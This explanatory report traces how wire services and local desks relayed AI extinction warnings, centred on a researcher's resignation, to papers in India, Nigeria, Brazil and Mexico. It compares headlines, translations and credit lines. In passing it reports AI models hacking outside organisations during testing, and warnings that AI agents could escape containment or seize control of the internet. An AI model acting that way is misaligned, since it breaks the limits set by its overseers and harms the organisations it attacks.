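# How news agencies and syndicated articles carry warnings of AI catastrophe to readers in India, Africa and Latin America

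## How agency and syndicated stories reach a newspaper

A news agency, or wire service, reports news and sells it to other outlets. Three cover general news worldwide: Reuters, which belongs to the Canadian company Thomson Reuters; Agence France-Presse (AFP), in Paris; and the Associated Press (AP), in New York. Newspapers, broadcasters and websites in India, Africa and Latin America subscribe to one or more of these. Much of their foreign news is agency copy, meaning text an agency wrote and a client printed whole, cut or lightly edited. They also carry syndicated articles, which one publication produced for its own readers and another reprints under licence.

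Warnings that artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity come mostly from the United States and Britain, where most leading AI companies and many of their critics are based. Readers in Lagos or Lima therefore often see these warnings in words chosen by someone at a news agency or a Western paper. Governments and scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether this kind of dependence distorts the news.

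Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or deaths on a comparable scale. Geo News in Pakistan ran an AFP story as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), in which Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans over the next decade at more than 10%. The term doesn't cover problems such as a chatbot inventing a court case, though newspapers file both under "AI". A story's frame is the way it presents what kind of problem it covers, who caused it and what should be done. An editor could frame Hubinger's remark as business news by leading with Anthropic's upcoming public share sale, or as a matter of public safety by leading with the calls for a slowdown. A local source is a quoted person or institution that works in the readers' country or region. For readers in Delhi, that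 would include a computer scientist at an Indian university but not Hubinger.

### One resignation, from California to the page

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His warning was one of several that month, and so many outlets printed it that its text is easy to trace.

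Newspapers could already read Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the AP story in Newsday, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). An agency sells newspapers a finished account of the posts, with the background filled in and the companies asked for comment. For large events, it first sends a one-line alert, then a few paragraphs, then a full story, which it revises as replies come in. Each revision reaches the newspaper's feed, but the newspaper may not publish it, so two papers can show readers different versions of the same story.

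AFP's account of the resignation went through at least two versions. Digital Journal, a Canadian site, posted *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) at 09:35 UTC on the Wednesday, and The Straits Times in Singapore published the same wording about two hours later as *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon's word was "gambling", which AFP's text used a few paragraphs down. The slip may have come from a translation, since French and Spanish each have one verb for playing and gambling, but that is a guess. By that evening Geo News had a version with "gambling" in the headline and the opening sentence, and a new line saying that neither company had immediately answered AFP.

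Stories arrive in a newspaper's publishing system with machine-readable labels. The page data for the Winnipeg Free Press version of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, list the wire outlet (AP), an urgency code of 3, a length of 551 words and the label "CP Article", which probably refers to the Canadian Press, Canada's national agency. Newsday, a daily on Long Island, published the same story with the tag "Wires bot". The timestamps on the two pages are 31 seconds apart. Automatic publication, in which no local editor chooses the story, is a likelier explanation for this than two editors picking it by hand at almost the same time.

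When an editor does choose, they first decide which section the story goes in, then settle the headline, cuts, picture and any additions. The resignation ran as world news in South Korea, science and technology in Pakistan, and business on the Indian portal Rediff. Researchers call this reshaping of a foreign story for a home audience domestication. The changes can be slight, as when The Straits Times' editors replaced AFP's weekdays with dates, turning "Sunday" into "Sept 13" in a story published on 9 September. They can also alter a claim. In The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a box of key facts above AFP's text attributes the 10 percent estimate to Anthropic, but the text presents it as Hubinger's own.

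Newspapers have the most room to depart from an agency's story in the headline. In Mexico, *Tres investigadores de Anthropic renuncian* (Gutierrez, 2026) reported that three researchers had resigned and warned that AI could kill us before 2030. AP's story that day reported one resignation and two current employees who agreed with it.

A translator's word choice can also change how certain a warning sounds. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Spanish agency EFE used the future tense *podrá* ("will be able to") in the version that ran as Público's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026). *Podría* would have kept the conditional, and Gutierrez's headline uses it.

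### Four routes into print

The simplest route is direct agency copy, where the paper subscribes to AFP, AP or Reuters and prints the stories it receives. In Latin America, much of this copy arrives in the reader's language. EFE, Spain's state-owned agency, competes there with the Spanish services of AFP, AP and Reuters, and Brazilian clients can buy copy in Portuguese. Agency staff, often outside the region, therefore do the translation and choose much of the wording. In Costa Rica, for example, La Nación carried the Coxon story as *Dimite un investigador de Anthropic que acusa a la empresa*, which Europa Press, a private Spanish agency, wrote in Madrid about an event in California.

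National agencies supply domestic clients, including many smaller papers, with foreign agencies' reports as well as their own stories. India has the Press Trust of India (PTI), which Indian newspapers own jointly, along with ANI, whose main business is video, and IANS. Nigeria has the state-owned News Agency of Nigeria. It is not always clear whether a story is relayed or original. PTI's account of the resignation appeared as Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) at 14:51 Indian time, 14 minutes before Digital Journal posted AFP's. PTI also dated the announcement to Wednesday, while AP and AFP dated it to Tuesday. Both details suggest that someone in Delhi wrote directly from the X post without waiting for a Western agency, although the times show when the clients published the stories, not when the agencies sent them. If so, PTI still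 relied on a foreign speaker, though not on a foreign agency.

Syndicated articles come from individual Western papers. The Indian business daily Mint prints pieces from The Wall Street Journal, and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil translates The New York Times and the Financial Times. These articles tend to be longer than agency stories and include the original paper's interviews. This matters for AI warnings because insiders often take their accounts to such outlets first, as Coxon did when he spoke to The Wall Street Journal and the American news site Axios. A paper without a licence can still summarise what he told them in a desk rewrite, a story that local staff assemble from agency or foreign reports, often without naming them clearly. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, a desk rewrite for the Free Press Journal of Mumbai, names Axios as the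 source of the interview.

Newspapers can also republish some articles for free. The best-known supplier is The Conversation, a non-profit network whose editors work with academics on short articles and release them under a Creative Commons licence. Any outlet may reprint them if it credits the author and doesn't change the text. The network has an African edition and publishes in Spanish and Portuguese. Of the four routes, this is the most likely to give a paper a free article by a local expert, if a local academic has written on the subject.

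### Credit lines and datelines

Readers, and researchers who count agency stories, rely heavily on the credit line, which names who wrote a story. It is a good guide when it names an agency. The credit line on Deccan Chronicle's *AI Firms Gamble With Our Lives* (2026) says only "PTI". Rediff's lists PTI as the source and the "Rediff Money Desk" as editor, and the desk did add a headline, a list of key points and subheadings to PTI's text.

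Other credit lines are less informative. The South African technology site TechCentral credited two long pieces that month, *'There are no adults in the room'* (2026) and *10 days that changed the course of AI* (2026), to "Agency Staff" without naming the agency. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* is credited to "FPJ Web Desk". Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) carries only the outlet's own name. It appeared on Monday 14 September but placed the announcement "on Tuesday", which suggests it was written the week before. The file name of its picture suggests the image came from the Financial Times, but the text may have come from elsewhere.

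A newspaper can also credit its own staff for what is nearly agency copy. The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), from Delhi, carries the line "By Pioneer News Service" and names PTI only under the photograph. Its opening differs from PTI's text on Rediff by a few words: "technology firms" has become "technology companies", and a race "toward developing" superintelligence has become a race "to develop" it. Another change is more serious. PTI had paraphrased Coxon, the only person quoted in The Pioneer's story, as saying that no other human activity poses a comparable level of danger, and The Pioneer put PTI's words in quotation marks.

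The Pioneer published a second version that day, *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), again under the house name. This one is a desk rewrite that cites The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider and also quotes Hubinger. The desk illustrated it with a file photograph of Anthropic's chief executive with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The two stories had quite different origins but the same credit line, so a count of credit lines would attribute both to The Pioneer. Such counts are best read as a minimum for the amount of agency material in a paper.

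The hidden author field on a web page is no more reliable than the visible byline for identifying who wrote a story. *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic por la falta de responsabilidad* (Vilasoa Boo, 2026), in the Spanish regional paper La Voz de Asturias, lists Paulino Vilasoa Boo in the hidden field, but its visible byline credits Javier Otazu Elcano of EFE, in London.

That "London" is a dateline, the place name at the head of a story, which traditionally marks where the reporter gathered the news. For the Coxon story, AFP's dateline was San Francisco, PTI's New Delhi, EFE's London and Europa Press's Madrid, so in most cases it showed where the writer was based. Newspapers can also easily drop a dateline or borrow one. Geo News dropped AFP's San Francisco while The Korea Times kept it, and The Pioneer's second version begins with "San Francisco" although its reporting came from American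 publications.

### Why editors buy

Newspapers use agency stories mainly because they cost less than original reporting. A subscription provides a steady supply of stories on every subject, and once a paper has paid for it, printing one more story adds almost nothing to the bill. A correspondent in San Francisco needs a salary, a visa and housing in an expensive city, and may produce only a few stories a week. Even a technology reporter at home is a large commitment for a small newsroom. Agencies negotiate fees with each client and seldom publish them, so an exact comparison is hard to make, but for a paper that prints a few AI stories a month, a correspondent would almost certainly cost more.

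Running agency copy is also faster than reporting the story independently. AP's reporter tried to reach Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of them replied immediately. A Nairobi paper doing its own reporting would have had to try the same three from several time zones away, with less chance of an answer, while its competitors had already published the story.

The legal protection a newspaper gets when it reprints an agency story varies by country. American courts have long protected a newspaper that reprints a reputable agency's story in good faith and with no reason to doubt it. Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan defamation law grew out of English common law, under which a person who repeats a libel can be liable for it, so the protection there is mostly practical. The agency's editors have already checked the text, and the licence covers copyright. This still helps a newsroom that has no lawyer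 to consult. Damian Radcliffe, who surveyed journalists in the Global South for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms there do not necessarily have much money or their own legal teams.

A newspaper's rivals have the same agency copy, and few readers will pay for a text they can find free on another site, so a paper that depends on subscriptions has some reason to write its own. Peru's El Comercio published its own subscriber-only explainer, Roca Canales (2026), *¿Frenar la IA antes de que sea tarde?*, on Thursday 10 September, two days after Coxon's post. It linked Coxon's exit to that of another Anthropic specialist months earlier.

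### The agencies' business in 2025 and 2026

Revenue is not growing at newspapers, the agencies' original customers. The publishers' association WAN-IFRA estimated that daily and weekly titles worldwide took in $125.7 billion in 2025, down 0.01% from the year before, with traditional sources of revenue still in decline (Tobitt, 2026, *Global news industry revenue level in 2025 as publishers diversify beyond print*).

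AP has moved furthest from newspapers. Its chief revenue officer told Axios' *Media Trends* that major newspaper companies now bring in less than 10% of its revenue, and that broadcasters, digital outlets and firms outside the news business have become more important. Two of the largest American newspaper groups, Gannett (now USA Today) and McClatchy, said in 2024 that they would stop licensing AP's news, and a third, Lee, has since tried to end its contract early. In April 2026 AP offered buyouts to some of its journalists. Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (2026) reported that AP's executive editor, Julie Pace, told staff the changes would affect less than 5% of the global news staff, mostly in the United States, and that AP would concentrate on "digital-first, visually led journalism". AP has more than doubled the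 number of its American video journalists since 2022. For foreign papers that buy text, the shift to video may matter more than the cuts, since an agency that earns its money from video has less reason to write for print.

AFP depends partly on the French state. The Taipei Times (2025) put AFP's 2024 revenue at €326.4 million, its profit at €200,000 and its state funding at €118.9 million. AFP's chief, Fabrice Fries, expected revenue to fall about €8 million short of budget after seven years of growth. He announced a savings drive and did not say whether jobs would be cut. Thomson Reuters is doing better, and Press Gazette listed it among the companies whose revenue grew in 2025. But most of its income comes from legal, tax and other professional information, so that growth is weak evidence of how the Reuters news service is doing.

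Automated translation has spread among the agencies' clients. In the last quarter of 2024, 221 journalists in more than 76 countries and territories answered Radcliffe's survey. They used AI widely, and popular uses included translation, transcription and summarising, but only 13% said their newsroom had a policy on AI. A news desk that once needed a translator or a Spanish-language agency can now turn an English story into Spanish, Hindi or Swahili in seconds, usually with no rule on who checks the translation or whether to tell readers about it.

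## How the main AI extinction warnings were printed, 2023 to 2026

Three joint statements brought catastrophic AI risk into ordinary newspapers between 2023 and 2025. Each was short, public and signed by famous people, so an agency could write a story about it within an hour or two. The warnings of September 2026 came instead from individual employees and executives over about two weeks. Editors in India, Africa and Latin America printed them as agency copy, syndicated articles, desk rewrites and a few features of their own.

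### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Reuters reported it on 29 March under a headline about Elon Musk, who had signed the letter. The first of the four people named on the story was a reporter in Bengaluru, where Reuters has a large newsroom. Any Indian paper that printed the story was therefore using a foreign agency's copy written partly in India.

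The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times and the BBC reported it the same day. News Express, a Nigerian site, ran the BBC's wording as *AI could lead to extinction experts warn*, keeping the British spelling "Centre" in the American group's name. The article reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported the statement, and that others thought the fears overblown. It also listed four possible disasters from the group's website: chemical weapons designed with drug-discovery tools, misinformation, power concentrated in a few hands, and human dependence on machines. Only the first plainly involves killing on a large scale.

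On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but AP's headline began with Prince Harry and Meghan, who had also signed. Reuters had done much the same with Musk. An agency writes for clients in dozens of countries, so a signatory whom readers everywhere recognise is more useful to it than a computer scientist most of them don't know.

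### The first day, 9 September 2026

When Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, it was Tuesday in California and already Wednesday in India. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) has both dates on one page. Coxon's embedded post is dated Wednesday, 9 September, while the AFP text around it puts his announcement on Tuesday. The time difference probably explains why PTI dated the resignation to Wednesday, since a writer in Delhi who looked at the post would have seen that date.

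The New Indian Express, a daily based in Chennai, had AFP's story online by 10:33 Indian time, more than four hours before PTI's report appeared on Rediff. PTI's writer may well have seen AFP's story, so the case that PTI worked independently is weaker than the publication times of the Canadian and Singaporean copies suggest.

American coverage was not far ahead of coverage elsewhere, and AP's was behind. AP's story appeared in the Winnipeg Free Press at 18:54 UTC, almost 14 hours after the Indian page. By then the technology site The Next Web had published its own account, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), at 07:33 UTC. Estado de Minas, a daily in Belo Horizonte, had posted AFP's Portuguese version at 09:19 UTC, and the Nigerian daily Leadership had published a report under the name of one of its own reporters ten minutes later.

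That report, *AI Researcher Resigns From Anthropic, Warns Super-Intelligence Threatens Humanity* (Chatta, 2026), takes less than a minute to read and doesn't appear to be AFP copy. Chatta writes that Coxon had warned that AI systems might get past security boundaries, reach critical infrastructure and gain power independently, none of which is in AFP's account. Chatta could have taken this from Coxon's later posts or from another outlet's summary of them. Either way, a Nigerian reporter wrote the story, and the warning in it was Coxon's alone, at least in the opening paragraphs.

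Brazilian readers had at least three versions to choose from that day, including AFP's. The news magazine Veja ran a staff report, *Pesquisador da Anthropic alerta para risco da IA ‘matar todos nós’* (Erlich, 2026), which it filed under economics. The financial site InfoMoney ran a longer story from Bloomberg, the American financial news company, titled *Pesquisador deixa Anthropic e acusa empresas de IA* (InfoMoney, 2026).

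The three differed on what Coxon had accused the companies of doing. His word was "gambling". Erlich and InfoMoney both used a close equivalent, *apostar*, to bet. AFP's headline in Estado de Minas, *Ex-pesquisador da OpenAI e da Anthropic acusa empresas* (2026), used *brincar*, which means to play as children do, or to joke. The next day, Correio do Brasil's *Ex-pesquisador da Anthropic vê risco de perda de controle da IA* (2026) used *jogar*, which can mean either to play a sport or to gamble. A Brazilian who saw only the headlines could have thought Coxon was calling the companies reckless, or merely frivolous. AFP's Portuguese text used the weaker *brincar* only in its headline and opening sentence, and used *apostar* when it quoted him further down.

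Plano Informativo, a news site in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, ran *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic* (Montañez Romero, 2026). The page lists Alejandro Montañez Romero as the author, but the summary shares about twenty consecutive words with the EFE story in Público, including the future tense that made Coxon's "could" more certain. The word *dimite* also suggests a Spanish source, since it is the usual verb in Spain for leaving a job in protest, while Mexican papers more often write *renuncia*. Like EFE, Montañez Romero called Coxon an engineer, although Coxon had worked in research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large quantities of data.

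The Indian weekly magazine Open published *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) under the byline "Open Bureau". According to its summary, some experts inside the laboratories "privately fear" a double-digit chance of extinction within a decade. Some may, but "privately" makes the figure in the news that day sound leaked, when Hubinger had posted it on X under his own name.

### Explainers and features, 10 to 19 September

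By Thursday most papers had reported the resignation, and they turned to articles explaining whether AI could kill everyone, which foreign suppliers also had ready.

On 10 September the Hindustan Times published *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026), which very probably came from The Wall Street Journal. The illustration is credited to the Journal, and its file name follows the Journal's format for pictures. The Hindustan Times also has the same parent company as Mint, which prints Journal articles under licence. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, since a picture credit does not establish who wrote the article. The summary mentions bots whose only goal is to make paper clips, but does not explain the reference. It comes from a thought experiment in which an AI with a harmless goal uses up everything on Earth, including people, in pursuing it.

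Indian-language papers relied more on their own desks. Amar Ujala, a large Hindi daily, published *क्या एआई इंसानों को ही खत्म कर देगा* ("Will AI finish off human beings?", 2026), an explainer by Riya Dubey of its Special Desk. According to its summary, the explainer covered Coxon's claim, Anthropic's reply and earlier warnings from leading experts. The paper illustrated it with its own graphic. Four days later it published *इंसानों को खत्म कर सकता है एआई* (2026) by a colleague, Kirtivardhan Mishra, on how the fear had brought Anthropic and OpenAI together and how Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk planned to slow the technology down.

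The second explainer's search keywords include "jacob cookson". Someone seems to have written Coxon's name in Hindi script and then spelled it back into English by ear, which would not happen if the desk had pasted from an English agency feed. This suggests that the desk wrote the text in Hindi, or at least reworked it heavily. The headlines and summaries still featured the same few Americans and Britons as the agency stories.

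The Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi, in Kerala, credited its report of 12 September to its Technology Desk, without naming a reporter. Its headline begins, in translation, "Humans could face extinction within three years" and ends with an OpenAI safety expert's call for quick regulation. The page's keywords include Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano, a well-known American specialist in AI safety. The report is one of the few here that didn't start from Coxon. Its three-year horizon was shorter than his "end of the decade" and much shorter than Hubinger's ten years, so its readers got a more urgent warning than AFP's readers did.

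AFP's explainer came out on Friday 11 September. Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) appeared at 09:30 UTC and Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) an hour and a half later. Geo is in Pakistan, outside the three regions, but its copy is a useful comparison because it shows how wide a range of opinion one agency text can hold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an AI beyond human control might spread new pathogens or provoke a nuclear war. He said current systems don't raise this fear, and that over the next year or two he worried more about people misusing AI. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" and thought the situation could still be managed. AFP also included the arguments that frightening claims help the companies attract investors before they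 sell shares, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses and discrimination.

This explainer was more balanced than most of the resignation stories, and none of the people in it was Pakistani. Geo News illustrated it with a Reuters photograph of a robot at an exhibition in New Delhi, which was the only thing on the page from South Asia. Its editors wrote a line under the headline using Russell's remark about hacking early warning systems to start a nuclear war. They may have chosen it for local readers, because Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it is also the most alarming quotation in the text.

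A little over two hours after Geo posted AFP's explainer, its sister paper The News International published *AI's dark side* (2026) under Ruqia Shahid's byline. The piece follows AFP's opening almost phrase by phrase. It changes "stark warnings" to "stern warnings" and AI that could "wipe out humanity" to AI that could "eradicate the human race", which adds nothing for Pakistani readers. AFP had written that experts "have long described the threat as critical" and then, in a separate sentence, that hundreds of them signed the 2023 statement. Shahid's version joins the two with "as", which makes the reasoning worse by presenting the signatures as the reason the threat is critical.

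Another staff article in The News International that afternoon, *Why AI researchers are suddenly warning about humanity's future* (2026), relies less on any one text. Pareesa Afreen opened with the reader's mother texting to ask if the story is true. She then cited Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and the American investor Paul Tudor Jones, who had compared the moment in a Wall Street Journal column to waiting for a hurricane. She ended with the credit-rating agency Fitch and the chance of an AI bubble bursting. Afreen took her own sceptical angle but drew only on Western sources.

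Coverage changed over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, when the heads of the AI companies joined in the warnings. On the Monday, The New Indian Express ran AP's explainer, datelined Los Angeles, as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), in the technology part of its lifestyle section. It led with Amodei's warning that large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more time into safeguards. Altman, whose weekend post was reported the day after Amodei's warning, said that development should go more slowly than it could, without stopping. AP also distinguished two kinds of catastrophe that other stories tended to conflate: an AI taking control from people, and people using AI to do something like spread a lethal disease.

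In Brazil, Correio Braziliense belongs to the same group as Estado de Minas, but on 13 September it took its story from the BBC. *Profissionais de IA estão 'genuinamente assustados' com futuro da humanidade* (Livesay, 2026) quotes a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic as saying that people in the industry are "genuinely frightened". Few reprints identify their origin as clearly as this page, which credits the BBC journalist Brandon Livesay. A line of its code, which ordinary readers never see, also marks the BBC's Portuguese site as the original publisher for search engines.

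Nigerian papers went furthest in writing their own features. Leadership returned to the subject on 16 September with *When The People Building AI Start To Worry* (Alabi-Henry, 2026). The feature opens with a computer that gets out of the controlled environment someone has locked it in, whereas the news reports had opened with a man leaving his job. AI systems had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer, and such incidents were in the news.

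Vanguard, a Lagos daily, did more to relate the subject to its readers' lives. The visible byline on its 19 September feature, *AI could ‘kill all humans’* (Oboh, 2026), is Juliet Umeh's, but the page data list Oboh as the author. The second half of the headline is "How safe are Nigerians?" Umeh started with students using chatbots for assignments and banks processing data with algorithms before turning to the week's news. King Charles III had told AI leaders in Scotland that the technology needed adequate controls before it was too late. Umeh pointed out that Nigerians are adopting AI quickly while the country's capacity to regulate it is still developing.

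Umeh also wrote that scientists have reached no consensus that AI will wipe out humanity, and that current systems lack the capabilities for a catastrophic loss of control. She named Bilal Chughtai, Coxon and Hubinger as experts who are worried. The feature connects the risk to Nigerian life and policy, but its warnings, including the quotation in the headline, come from abroad.

### Fifteen stories side by side

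The table below gives examples and is not a representative sample. The stories came from keyword searches, which favour large websites, English text and headlines with "Anthropic" or "extinction" in them. India and Brazil account for eleven of the fifteen rows, and Kenya, South Africa and Argentina have none. The table therefore can't be used to estimate what share of coverage comes from agencies. The last two columns are based on headlines, summaries and opening passages, so a story with a local voice further down could look more foreign here than it is.

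| Outlet and country | Date, Sept 2026 | Credited author | People quoted or named | Local addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Indian Express, India | 9 | AFP | Coxon, Hubinger | New headline, links to the paper's earlier stories |
| Open Magazine, India | 9 | "Open Bureau" | Coxon | Own headline and summary |
| Hindustan Times, India | 10 | Picture credit to The Wall Street Journal | Unnamed AI researchers | None |
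| Amar Ujala, India | 10 | Riya Dubey, Special Desk | An Anthropic researcher | Hindi text, own graphic |
| Mathrubhumi, India | 12 | "Technology Desk" | Williams, Christiano | Malayalam text |
| Amar Ujala, India | 14 | Kirtivardhan Mishra, Special Desk | Altman, Amodei, Musk | Hindi text |
| The New Indian Express, India | 14 | Associated Press | Amodei, Altman | Link to an earlier story |
| Leadership, Nigeria | 9 | Zuleihat Chatta | Coxon | None |
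| Vanguard, Nigeria | 19 | Juliet Umeh | King Charles, Chughtai, Coxon, Hubinger | Nigerian uses of AI, state of regulation |
| Estado de Minas, Brazil | 9 | AFP | Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki | None |
| Veja, Brazil | 9 | Felipe Erlich | Coxon | Own headline and summary |
| InfoMoney, Brazil | 9 | Bloomberg | Coxon | None |
| Correio Braziliense, Brazil | 13 | Brandon Livesay, BBC | A former Anthropic researcher | None |
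| Plano Informativo, Mexico | 9 | Alejandro Montañez Romero | Coxon | None |
| Geo News, Pakistan (comparison) | 11 | AFP | Russell, Abbass, Coxon, Hubinger | Line under the headline, photograph from New Delhi |

Six of the fifteen stories name a reporter who appears to work for the outlet, more than one would expect if outlets simply depended on agencies. At least one of the six, the Mexican story, closely follows an agency text. The fourth column varies much less than the third. The people in the stories are nearly all American or British, whoever the reporter is, and no row has an Indian, Nigerian, Brazilian or Mexican expert. This is partly because the event was a resignation in San Francisco, which had few participants elsewhere. The explainers are a fairer test, because their reporters are free to call a nearby university. Judging by their headlines, summaries and openings, the explainers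 in the table have no local expert either.

### One AFP story in India and Brazil

AFP's account of the resignation is the best text to compare closely, because clients in several countries printed it under AFP's name. The Straits Times carried a nearly complete English text. Its headline and opening match those on the Canadian site BNN Bloomberg, so the headline is very likely AFP's own.

| | AFP's English text in The Straits Times | The New Indian Express | Estado de Minas |
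|---|---|---|---|
| Time on 9 Sept (UTC) | 11:24 | 05:03 | 09:19 |
| Headline | Quotes Coxon as accusing the companies of "playing with our lives" | Says AI "could kill us by decade-end" and that a safety executive agrees | Accuses the companies of "playing with our lives", in Portuguese |
| Hubinger's belief | AI could kill "all humans" | Same | AI can kill "human beings" |
| Hubinger on current models | The risk is "low" | Same | Absent after his estimate |
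| Companies' failure to reply to AFP | Absent | Present | Present |
| Additions | AI-generated summary | Coxon's post, links to stories on AI hacking and Anthropic's share sale | None |

The Indian desk left AFP's sentences almost unchanged but replaced its headline about the companies' conduct with one about death. Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and the new headline turned this into a flat prediction in quotation marks. The desk also moved Hubinger's agreement from the middle of the story to the headline and the line below it. A reader who stopped there would have seen a stronger warning than AFP's headline gave. The rest of the article kept all of AFP's qualifications, including Hubinger's view that current models pose little risk, and linked to the paper's story on how Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing.

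In Brazil, the translation weakened the warning in the body of the story. Hubinger had written "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The Portuguese text said he believed AI can kill *seres humanos*, human beings. Without "all", the sentence no longer describes extinction and could refer to a fatal accident with a self-driving car. His estimate of more than 10% comes next, so the text attaches a probability of human extinction to a much milder claim. His job title may also have misled some readers, since *diretor de segurança* can mean either head of security or head of safety.

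The Portuguese text is also less favorable to Anthropic. AFP's English version reported that Coxon considers the company's efforts genuine, and that Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development because less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate. Estado de Minas reported the dropped promise and Coxon's view that no company can do this responsibly on its own, but omitted the reason for dropping the promise and his view that the company's efforts are genuine. The Portuguese text does add that Coxon is British and makes clear that Hubinger gave his figure in a personal capacity, which the English leaves readers to infer.

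AFP's Portuguese desk probably made all these changes. The Brazilian page has a placeholder instead of a picture and a stock description of the paper's world news instead of a summary, so the paper seems to have published the story automatically. If AFP did make the changes, every Brazilian client that took the same feed received the same mistranslation.

The line about the companies not replying appears in Geo News' evening version, but it was not a late addition. The Indian copy had it early in the morning, and The Straits Times lacked it six hours later, so AFP was probably circulating more than one version at once.

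Papers in richer countries made similar errors. The Straits Times summary, labelled as AI-generated, says Anthropic admitted that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI. In AFP's text, Hubinger makes that admission. Fortune put its own headline on AP's version of the story, referring to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab". He had spent those three years at two laboratories and joined Anthropic only in 2026.

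### OpenAI's dismissals in October

Safety researchers leaving a laboratory were in the news again a month later, when OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers disputed that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety.

AP reported the dismissals under the headline *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out, so the phrase "in dispute over AI risks" is closer to the researchers' account than to the company's. Foreign desks that ran the headline unchanged would have passed on that reading, whereas changing the phrase to "over leaked information" would have passed on OpenAI's. Few newsrooms in Lagos or São Paulo could have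 checked either account themselves.

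## The view that dependence on Western agencies distorts the news

Scholars and diplomats developed the dependency view between the 1960s and the 1980s. They argued that reliance on Western agencies lets outsiders decide what counts as news in poorer countries and how readers there first understand it. A newspaper that cannot check a foreign story has to trust whoever wrote it. The argument was developed with wars, coups and trade in mind, and some parts of it fit warnings of extinction from AI better than others.

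### How an event becomes news

Much of the theory goes back to Galtung and Ruge (1965), two researchers at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, they asked why newspapers print some foreign events and ignore the rest, and proposed twelve factors. They took eight from the psychology of perception and expected them to hold in any culture. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one issue and the next, is large, has a clear meaning, touches the reader's culture or interests, and fits what people expect while still being rare or surprising. It also helps if the subject is already in the news, or if the page needs a story of that kind for balance. They thought the other four factors mattered at least in the West, where papers prefer elite nations, elite people, events they can attribute to particular individuals, and bad outcomes.

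Galtung and Ruge also argued that each person who handles a story, starting with the journalist, exaggerates whatever made it newsworthy. An agency story may pass through seven or eight steps between the event and the page, while a story from a paper's own correspondent needs only two. A longer chain gives more chances for distortion, although they granted that it also gives editors more material to choose from.

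They tested some of this on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers, covering the crises in Congo and Cuba in 1960 and Cyprus in 1964. Foreign agencies supplied about 95% of the news items, and even Norway's national agency nearly always passed on someone else's copy. Ordinary people appeared often in the Cyprus coverage, but the newspapers quoted them in only two of 612 items.

Galtung and Ruge's study supports the dependency view less than one might expect from a founding text. Norway was a rich Western country, so heavy use of agencies was not limited to poor ones. The papers ran too few correspondents' stories for a good comparison with agency copy, so it is hard to say that the agencies caused the pattern. The data did not confirm the hypothesis that news from distant nations is more negative. Galtung and Ruge wrote that they were hypothesising the factors, not demonstrating them.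 *International News*, a 1974 critique in the same journal, judged most later tests unsatisfactory and warned that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove.

In 1962 the Kenyan politician Tom Mboya complained that foreign-owned newspapers in Africa wrote as though they were in London, Paris or New York, "where the problems and anxieties are entirely different".

Galtung (1971) later built the complaint into a general theory of inequality between nations. *A Structural Theory of Imperialism* divides the world into Center and Periphery nations, each with its own elite. The Periphery sells raw materials and the Center processes them, so research, skills and related industries develop in the Center. Galtung thought news worked the same way, because the Periphery "produces events that the Center turns into news", and journalists learn to see events from the Center's point of view.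 He added that Periphery nations write and read little about each other, because the local elites who produce and consume the press most want to know about the Center.

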